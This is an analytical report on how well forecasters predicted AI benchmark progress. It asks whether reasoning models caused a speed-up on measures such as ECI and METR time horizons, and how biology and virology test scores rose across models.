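The high-elicitation forecasts are the fairer comparison, because the outcomes are the best published scores. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models trained to use more test-time compute might invalidate their predictions and bring faster progress, but progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than they predicted. Some of the leaderboard agents already used extra test-time compute on retries, so the forecast may have included part of its effect.

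On Cybench the forecast was clearly too low, so faster general progress cannot explain both errors, but elicitation might. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their low and high Cybench forecasts were close together, and suggested that people had put far less effort into getting good scores on it. On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast exceeded the low one by 1.7 in log-odds. Adding that difference to the low Cybench forecast would have given 87%, a little above the actual result. Better agents could therefore explain the whole Cybench error, although this calculation cannot show that they did.

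Reasoning models are a more plausible cause of the forecasting error on RE-Bench. The researchers expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had already beaten the median human expert by the spring of 2025, on five of the tasks and with a total time budget of 32 hours. But METR had put little effort into elicitation for the older scores, so part of the error may come from comparing a lightly tuned agent with a better one.

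### Misses before reasoning models

Forecasters had made larger errors years earlier. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on the platform Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy. The questions asked for the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which DeepSeek later tested R1. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

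| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 0.6 |

The MMLU error includes a correction for guessing. Both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain some of the overconfidence on MMLU. It explains little of the overconfidence on MATH, where Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

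OpenAI released the first reasoning model more than two years after these questions closed, so reasoning models cannot have caused the errors. The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step and got its best score by voting among many answers. Written reasoning and test-time compute therefore contributed to both the 2022 surprise and the later one, but Minerva did not have the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

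The size of the MATH error also depended on luck. Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Other forecasters had done no better. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts were too aggressive. However, on a benchmark of deliberately altered images, progress was somewhat slower than the Hypermind forecasters predicted.

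Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well with forecasts from the same date. Its final median for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, which was too high. But Hypermind's July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, too low by about 1.0 in log-odds after correcting for guessing.

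Given these results, habitual caution probably doesn't explain every later error. By 2023 the better-informed forecasters no longer consistently guessed too low on these two tests. If the same people then guessed too low in late 2024, something new had probably happened. Less informed forecasters had guessed too low before, so their later low forecasts could occur without a new cause.

Experts also misjudged broader questions. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on their blog Planned Obsolescence about a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning experts expected models to take years to write a good high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. In a 2016 survey, experts had underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics and games.

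### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, and 80 experts. They made predictions, argued in teams and revised their answers. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI:

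| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The errors on MATH and MMLU were already visible a year before o1-preview. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 25% chance for MATH. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50% around the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggested that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. That would make part of the difference between the groups a baseline error, like the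 one biosecurity experts may have made later.

The Olympiad question is different because it was settled after September 2024, by reasoning models that achieved gold-level scores, which makes it the tournament's best evidence that reasoning training mattered. But Google DeepMind had come within one point of a gold medal in July 2024 with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof had learned through reinforcement learning to write proofs that a computer could check, and people translated the Olympiad problems into a formal language for it. The outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance therefore nearly happened before OpenAI released o1-preview.

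Participants also underestimated how much companies would spend on training. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Cotra and Piper expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025, and predicted that this growth would surprise people again. Forecasters who underestimate spending will also underestimate compute, and therefore capabilities, even if training methods never change.

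The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines removed only 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. The participants' excessive caution about AI therefore did not extend to technology in general.

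MATH shows most clearly what happened before and after September 2024. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters predicted a best score just above 50% for June 2025. Minerva reached that level three years early, and the best score was 69.6% by June 2023. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result before 2025. The answer was 94.8%, the score OpenAI had published for o1. In log-odds, the best score rose by 0.8 between June 2022 and June 2023, and by another 2.1 by the end of 2024.

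The Metaculus crowd had expected most of that second rise before any reasoning model was public. Its median for June 2024 was 91.1%, which is 1.5 higher in log-odds than the 2023 result. The crowd's final answer to Barnett's question, 95%, was almost exactly right, but it shows little foresight because OpenAI had published o1's score more than three months before the question closed.

### Early forecasts of dangerous abilities

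Numerical forecasts of dangerous capabilities from before September 2024 are much harder to find. The 2022 tournament had 14 questions on biological risk, including engineered pathogens, laboratory leaks, state weapons programmes, vaccines and malaria deaths, but none was about how well AI models would perform in biology. In an account of the results written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams suggested "the progress of AI in understanding biology" as a subject for future questions.

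Most of the tournament's teams thought technology would make pathogens easier to synthesise or modify, and so give more people the means to create a dangerous one. But they recorded no estimate of how much AI models would contribute, so nobody can compare their 2022 views with a later virology score. Biology has no equivalent of Steinhardt's contest, which had annual forecasts and results on a fixed test.

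Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known early prediction. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that models could fill in, incompletely and unreliably, some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon. He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that they could fill in all the missing steps if developers did not add safeguards.

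That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to people with basic technical training. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology. Judged by these decisions, Amodei's predicted timing was about right, or a few months late. But his own company made one of the decisions, and both were precautionary and did not show that a model could supply every missing step.

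Amodei had extrapolated from models without reasoning training, so someone could have expected AI to give dangerous help with biology by 2025 or 2026 without foreseeing o1. This weakens the case that o1 made later forecasts wrong, but doesn't rule it out. Amodei may have been right only because reasoning training made up for less progress from larger pre-training runs than he expected.

Developers' early safety policies described thresholds for dangerous capabilities but did not predict when models would cross them, so they cannot be counted as early or late forecasts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework required testing after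 each twofold increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. These rules show that both companies had considered that a new method might make their models more dangerous.

### Who expected gains from reasoning

Researchers had already described most of the ingredients of reasoning models. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times more compute while a model answers could often replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. Later that year Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

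Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training, about tenfold, falls inside that range. Readers of Davidson and colleagues had reason to allow for a gain of that size from some new method. But neither Davidson and colleagues nor Villalobos and Atkinson said when the next large gain would come or which test scores it would raise.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer in June 2024. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models could use only a few hundred tokens of thought productively, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan, correct errors and use millions. This describes o1 fairly well, and he wrote it three months before OpenAI released o1-preview. He also said it was plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He did not estimate the effect of longer reasoning on particular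 benchmark scores.

When Steinhardt forecast the June 2023 result on the MATH benchmark, he estimated how many percentage points each possible source of improvement might add. One source was better step-by-step reasoning, by which he mainly meant gains made while the model answers. The best score rose by about 19 points that year, and he later attributed about 8 of those points to it.

Those 8 points probably came from training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper that reported the record, researchers had a model write solutions to practice problems, then trained it on the solutions with correct final answers. They intended only to teach it a readable format. Repeating that cycle thousands of times, with new solutions from the improved model each time, comes close to the loop that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. The paper was public by June 2023, so forecasters had more than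 a year to ask what would happen if a developer ran the loop on a large scale.

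## Whether general progress sped up because of reasoning models

A single benchmark can't show whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. Scores on an easy test stop rising near 100%, and scores on a very hard one stay near zero for years before rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon avoid this problem, and most of the argument about whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress relies on them.

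### How the two measures work

ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, use the same formula as Epoch's mathematics index, but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The log-odds of a score equal α × (C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores (1,324 in the original analysis). The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough other models link the benchmarks. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force progress to look steady.

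The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model without reasoning training, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

For the time horizon, METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the formula that METR fits to each model's results. It is equivalent to

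chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β is a slope, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. Horizons have no upper limit, and researchers usually plot their logarithm against release date. A straight line on that plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR's first estimate was a doubling every seven months since 2019.

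The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Their conversion formula implies that the time horizon doubles with every increase of about 4.5 ECI points.

### Eight ways to draw the trend

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested eight shapes for the trend. The simplest was one straight line. Another used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, and a third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five were curves that steepen over time, ranging from a line that curves slightly upward to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

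A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged the curve shapes by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each shape to only the oldest models, predicted the models released in the next six months, and recorded the typical error. It then repeated this, adding one data point each time. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three companies.

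The two-line shape predicted best for ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on each, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. A smoothly steepening curve would mean that progress had been speeding up all along, with no special event in September 2024. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that reasoning models caused the speedup.

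The two-line shape also had the advantage of hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and no reason to sort models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones.

The exception was WeirdML V2, the coding test on which progress stayed on a single straight line. Epoch suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on work with so few attempts and no outside tools. If so, progress stayed steady where there was less reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up elsewhere. The other possibility is that the pace did change, but the change is hard to detect because the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

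Trend lines also can't separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and long written reasoning, because developers adopted all three within the same few months.

### The jump and the slope

Epoch AI later repeated the ECI fit with data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, and the best non-reasoning models by 6.

These rates show roughly how far a trend forecast would have missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. Adding 6 points for a year of progress at the old rate gives a forecast of about 136 for June 2025. OpenAI's o3-pro, released that month, scored 147.5, so the forecast was about 11.5 points too low, or nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

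Reasoning models could have produced a gap like this by starting from a higher level (the jump) or by improving faster afterwards (the slope). Epoch's fitted lines show how much each contributed. The line for ordinary models ends in February 2025, so the later values in the table assume it continued at the same rate.

| Date | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | Gap | Part due to jump | Part due to slope |
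|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 12 June 2025 | 137.4 | 147.9 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 13.5 |

The jump accounts for nearly half of the gap after nine months, but only a quarter after 21 months. This matters because the jump is much easier to credit to reasoning training than the slope, which reflects everything developers did to improve their models after September 2024, such as building larger data centres, collecting better data and writing better agent software.

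Epoch's sorting of the models adds to this problem because it counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. From March 2025 onwards, the reasoning line is therefore the line for all the best models, and its slope would look the same if something else had sped up progress in 2025.

Pairs of similar models give a more direct estimate of the jump. The scores below come from the same Epoch data.

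| Ordinary model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |

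The four differences are similar, although they come from four companies and span almost a year. Each equals about one year of progress at the old rate. They are rough because most of the individual scores have a 90% interval several points wide and some pairs differ in more than reasoning training. The full o1 scored 142.7, 13.6 points above GPT-4o, so the small difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview may understate what the method could do with further development.

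Reasoning models clearly rose above the old trend only in December 2024, with the full o1. The better of the two released that September, o1-mini, scored 136.6, just below the top of Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting ordinary model in the middle of that month, which was 137.7.

### The timing objection

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should not have started before they existed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, fitted a line with one bend to the best ECI scores since late 2021. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Scores rose 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ended before o1-preview's release in September.

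Time horizons give a similar result. An analyst refitted the trend in METR's data many times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median date for the bend was late April 2024, and in 95% of the refits it came before the middle of May.

The scores of ordinary models support the same conclusion. Their best ECI score rose by 3.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. It rose by another 7.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 11 points a year. The average over both periods was 6 points a year, but the rate in the second period was not much slower than the reasoning models' 14 points a year.

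On METR's original set of tasks, the early reasoning models barely stand out:

| Model | Released | Type | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Ordinary | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Ordinary | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Reasoning | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | Ordinary | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 39 minutes |
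| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Reasoning | 56 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 91 minutes |

The longest time horizon among Anthropic's models tripled in four months without a reasoning model, and the company's October model did better than o1-preview. The margins of error are wide (14 to 59 minutes for the October model), but these figures show no sign of a sudden change in September 2024.

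One reply is that the date of a bend is a poor guide to the date of its cause. Epoch's fit to METR's data put the bend in October 2024, six months later than the median of the refits. More importantly, Epoch required the two parts of its ECI line to meet. If scores actually jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, a line that can bend but not jump would have to steepen before September to reach the higher level in time. The two separate lines in Epoch's later analysis cross in early February 2024, about seven months before o1-preview, even though the reasoning line includes no models from before September. A bend in April is therefore roughly what this method would produce if reasoning models had caused the whole speed-up.

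This argument accounts for the bend, but it can't explain why ordinary models also improved faster from mid-2024. Some people suspect that developers were already training ordinary models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. That would fit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet being unusually good at software work for its time, but Anthropic has published too little about its training for outsiders to check. If they are right, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards caused the speed-up, and o1-preview was only its most visible product. Forecasters would still have missed a change in training, but that change would have begun earlier than under the common-cause hypothesis.

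Developers could also train ordinary models partly on the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. Some of the fast progress in ordinary models after September 2024 may therefore be an indirect effect of reasoning training.

Ordinary models released in 2025 give some idea of what would have happened without reasoning models. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 in April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July without long reasoning. Extending Epoch's line for ordinary models to July gives 138. The best model without long reasoning in mid-2025 was about 7 points behind o3-pro, a gap equal to 60% of the 11.5-point miss. The pairs of similar models suggest nearly the same share, between 50% and 65%.

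By this estimate, the strong form of the hypothesis narrowly holds for a general trend forecast made in June 2024. The true share could be higher, because by 2025 the leading companies were focusing mainly on reasoning models, and ordinary models could learn from them. It could also be lower, because some of the gap between o3-pro and Kimi K2 must come from OpenAI's greater resources.

### A backtest from September 2024

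Ho and colleagues asked what their method would have predicted just before reasoning models arrived. They fitted a straight line to the best capability scores up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though they had deliberately chosen the worst possible date to start it and every model that set a new record after October was a reasoning model.

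The size of the miss depends on where the trend line starts, so 11.5 points may overstate it. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year starts from GPT-4, which was so strong that Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points almost a year later. Starting from such a strong model makes the old trend look slow. The line that starts in 2021 rises at 8.3 points a year up to its bend. That rate gives a forecast of 138.3 for June 2025 and reduces the miss to 9.2 points. A line fitted in September 2024 would also have included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models released after April, when progress may already have been faster.

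A forecaster who extrapolated a long-run trend in general capability would have done reasonably well without knowing about reasoning models. This limits how much of any forecasting error reasoning models can explain. If a forecast for a particular test was far too low, part of the error must be because scores on that test rose faster than general capability, or because the forecaster expected less progress than the trend implied.

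Ho and colleagues also measured how often their method finds speed-ups that aren't there. They generated artificial data in which progress was steady and tested whether the method would find a doubling of pace. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. On the real data, the method found a speed-up of 1.95 times in April 2024, just under the threshold of two. A bend in a trend line is therefore weak evidence on its own. The 2024 speed-up is more believable because it appears in different measures and because similar models with and without reasoning training differ by about the amount needed to explain it.

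### Whether the gains will level off

Ge and colleagues accept that reasoning models drove recent progress and draw the opposite conclusion about the future. In their model, a time horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, growing fast up to a midpoint and then levelling off. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of such curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, can look like steady exponential growth as long as new ones keep arriving, but growth stops when no more arrive.

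The fit to 15 of METR's leading models puts the midpoint of the base curve in November 2024 and the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The fit can't establish that reasoning caused the growth, because Ge and colleagues built that assumption into their model. The model has six main parameters for 15 AI models, compared with two for METR's straight line, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted. Its errors were smaller than those of METR's line, but they compared squared errors in minutes. An error of 30 minutes on a recent AI model therefore counts 36 times as much as an error of five minutes on an old one, even if the old one's whole horizon was five minutes. This makes the comparison depend mostly on the last few AI models. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile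 exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

They also fitted a single S-curve to the same horizons, but a later result already counts against it. The curve reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, 6 June 2025. The best models of that spring and summer had horizons of about 90 to 110 minutes, so the curve should level off somewhat above three hours. The last model in the data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the same tasks was 289 minutes, or almost five hours. The margin of error runs from under two hours to 20 hours, so this one result does not refute the curve.

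The two-part model is harder to test because it predicts no slowdown before July 2026. Progress had not slowed by June. The best ECI score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, that increase would roughly triple the time horizon. The most detailed evidence for the months after July comes from inside one company.

### A second speed-up in 2026

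From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as concluding that Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This speedup is the opposite of the plateau that Ge and colleagues' model predicts, although METR used a different measure and studied only one company.

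METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate of the speed-up is better supported than the explanation for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell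 by how much.

The public evidence on the cause is indirect. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic also said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated in July that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of its researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

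The estimated speed-up also varies with the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's cautions that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been faster than its records show.

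Epoch's public scores suggest that part of the effect is specific to Anthropic. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by about 13 ECI points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period 3 points behind OpenAI and ended it slightly ahead, so some of its progress was catching up. The best score from any company kept rising at close to the 14 points a year it had averaged since o1. Unreleased models, which METR's estimate partly relies on, could be improving faster than that.

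If the second speed-up is real, the arrival of reasoning models cannot be its direct cause. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic already had reasoning models for the last eight months of that period. Reasoning models are still indirectly linked to the speed-up, because the models now helping with AI research are reasoning models.

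The second speed-up began only about three months before the end of 2025, so it has little bearing on forecasts for that date. It matters more for forecasts for late 2026. If those turn out too low, forecasters may have fully accounted for reasoning models but failed to anticipate their effect on AI research.

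## Which models raised biology and chemistry scores

Before OpenAI released o1-preview, models without reasoning training had already outscored the typical expert virologist on a hard test of laboratory troubleshooting. Reasoning models then scored even higher. The share of improvement that came from reasoning models varies by test, partly because recalling a fact, working out why an experiment failed and planning a new one are different skills.

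### What the tests demand

| Test | Main demand | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Biology | Recall of specialist knowledge | Multiple choice |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting, often from an image | Multiple choice, with several correct options |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | Multiple choice, or free text in OpenAI's version |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | Short answer |
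| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test | Know-how that people rarely write down | Multiple choice |
| UK AI Security Institute's long-form tasks | Planning a whole experiment | A full written protocol |

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to molecular biology. Other parts of LAB-Bench test whether models can read figures, work with DNA and protein sequences, and plan cloning experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* lists VCT and LAB-Bench among the three public tests that developers use most often.

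VCT comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

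SecureBio then gave virologists other questions from the test, matched to the specialities each had named. They averaged only 22.1%. One reason is that the test gives credit only for selecting every correct option and no wrong ones, so guessing rarely works. Another is that each official answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and a single expert often disagrees with the group.

OpenAI uses a related set of 350 SecureBio questions, each with one correct option. Human experts average 40% on that version. Scores on the two versions therefore can't be compared directly.

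### Virology scores by model

The table combines SecureBio's results with those in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). For the last column, SecureBio compared each model with each virologist on the questions that the virologist had answered. A dash means that neither source gives a score.

| Model | Released | Type | VCT score | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
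| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Ordinary | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Ordinary | – | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | Ordinary | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | – | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Reasoning | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | Reasoning | 52.0% | 100% |

All three ordinary models beat the median virologist. SecureBio concluded that AI's lead over virologists did not come from reasoning models, and said Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first to beat them, in February 2024. That date may be slightly early, because Google updated the model several times in 2024 under the same name. GPT-4o's score on OpenAI's single-answer version of the test broadly supports SecureBio's conclusion. It scored 41%, about level with the human average.

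SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the comparison only in April 2025, after running the finished test on older models. By then, models had been at or above the level of a typical expert for more than a year, but most people had no way to know.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how much of the later lead reasoning models could explain. The experts' 22.1% is −1.26 on that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% is −0.68 and o3's 43.8% is −0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, was therefore 57% of the way from the average expert to o3. The other 43% includes the effect of reasoning training and of every other difference between an Anthropic model from October 2024 and an OpenAI model released six months later.

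That calculation assumes Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not trained with the new methods. If Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks, as some people suspect, a little of the 57% could also come from those methods. But practice at programming probably wouldn't teach a model much about failed virus cultures, and the suspicion doesn't extend to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Comparing only OpenAI's models makes reasoning training look more important. GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts and o1 outperformed 89%. However, GPT-4o was the weakest of the three ordinary models on this test. o1 led it by 36 percentage points, but led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 14. Ranks can also exaggerate a modest improvement, because a slightly better model may pass many experts with similar scores.

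SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists. A PhD student with a failed experiment might ask several colleagues for advice, while a model was trained on the equivalent of hundreds of such conversations in papers, forums and patents. If so, the advantage comes mostly from pre-training.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude went from below world-class experts on VCT to comfortably above them within a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed three-quarters of SecureBio's virologists four months before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

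### GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows how far OpenAI could get without reasoning training. OpenAI described it as its largest and most knowledgeable model, built by scaling up pre-training, and contrasted it with the company's reasoning models. The table compares the three models using OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) and *GPT-4.5 system card*. The GPT-4o scores are calculated from the differences OpenAI reported.

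| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, one correct option | 41% | 56% | 59% | 40% (average) |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 29% | 33–34% | 38.4% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, free text | 16% | 18% | 24% | 42% (median) |

On the virology questions, GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o was 83% as large as o1's. The three-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 could be chance, since a score near 58% on 350 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If OpenAI had never trained a reasoning model, its best virology score in February 2025 might have been almost the same.

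Reasoning models had a larger advantage on the other two tests. GPT-4.5 made about 70% of o1's log-odds improvement on BioLP-Bench and under 30% on ProtocolQA, though the second figure is very uncertain because ProtocolQA has only 108 questions. Still, a large advantage on ProtocolQA makes sense. In the free-text version, a scientist has got a bad result by following a protocol with a serious mistake in it, and the model must find the mistake without answer options. It may have to trace the consequences of several steps, which reasoning training should help with.

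The shares would change if OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 partly on the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI mentioned "new supervision techniques". If those relied on such output, GPT-4.5's scores are higher than pre-training alone would have produced. Its improvement over GPT-4o in virology also took a much larger model.

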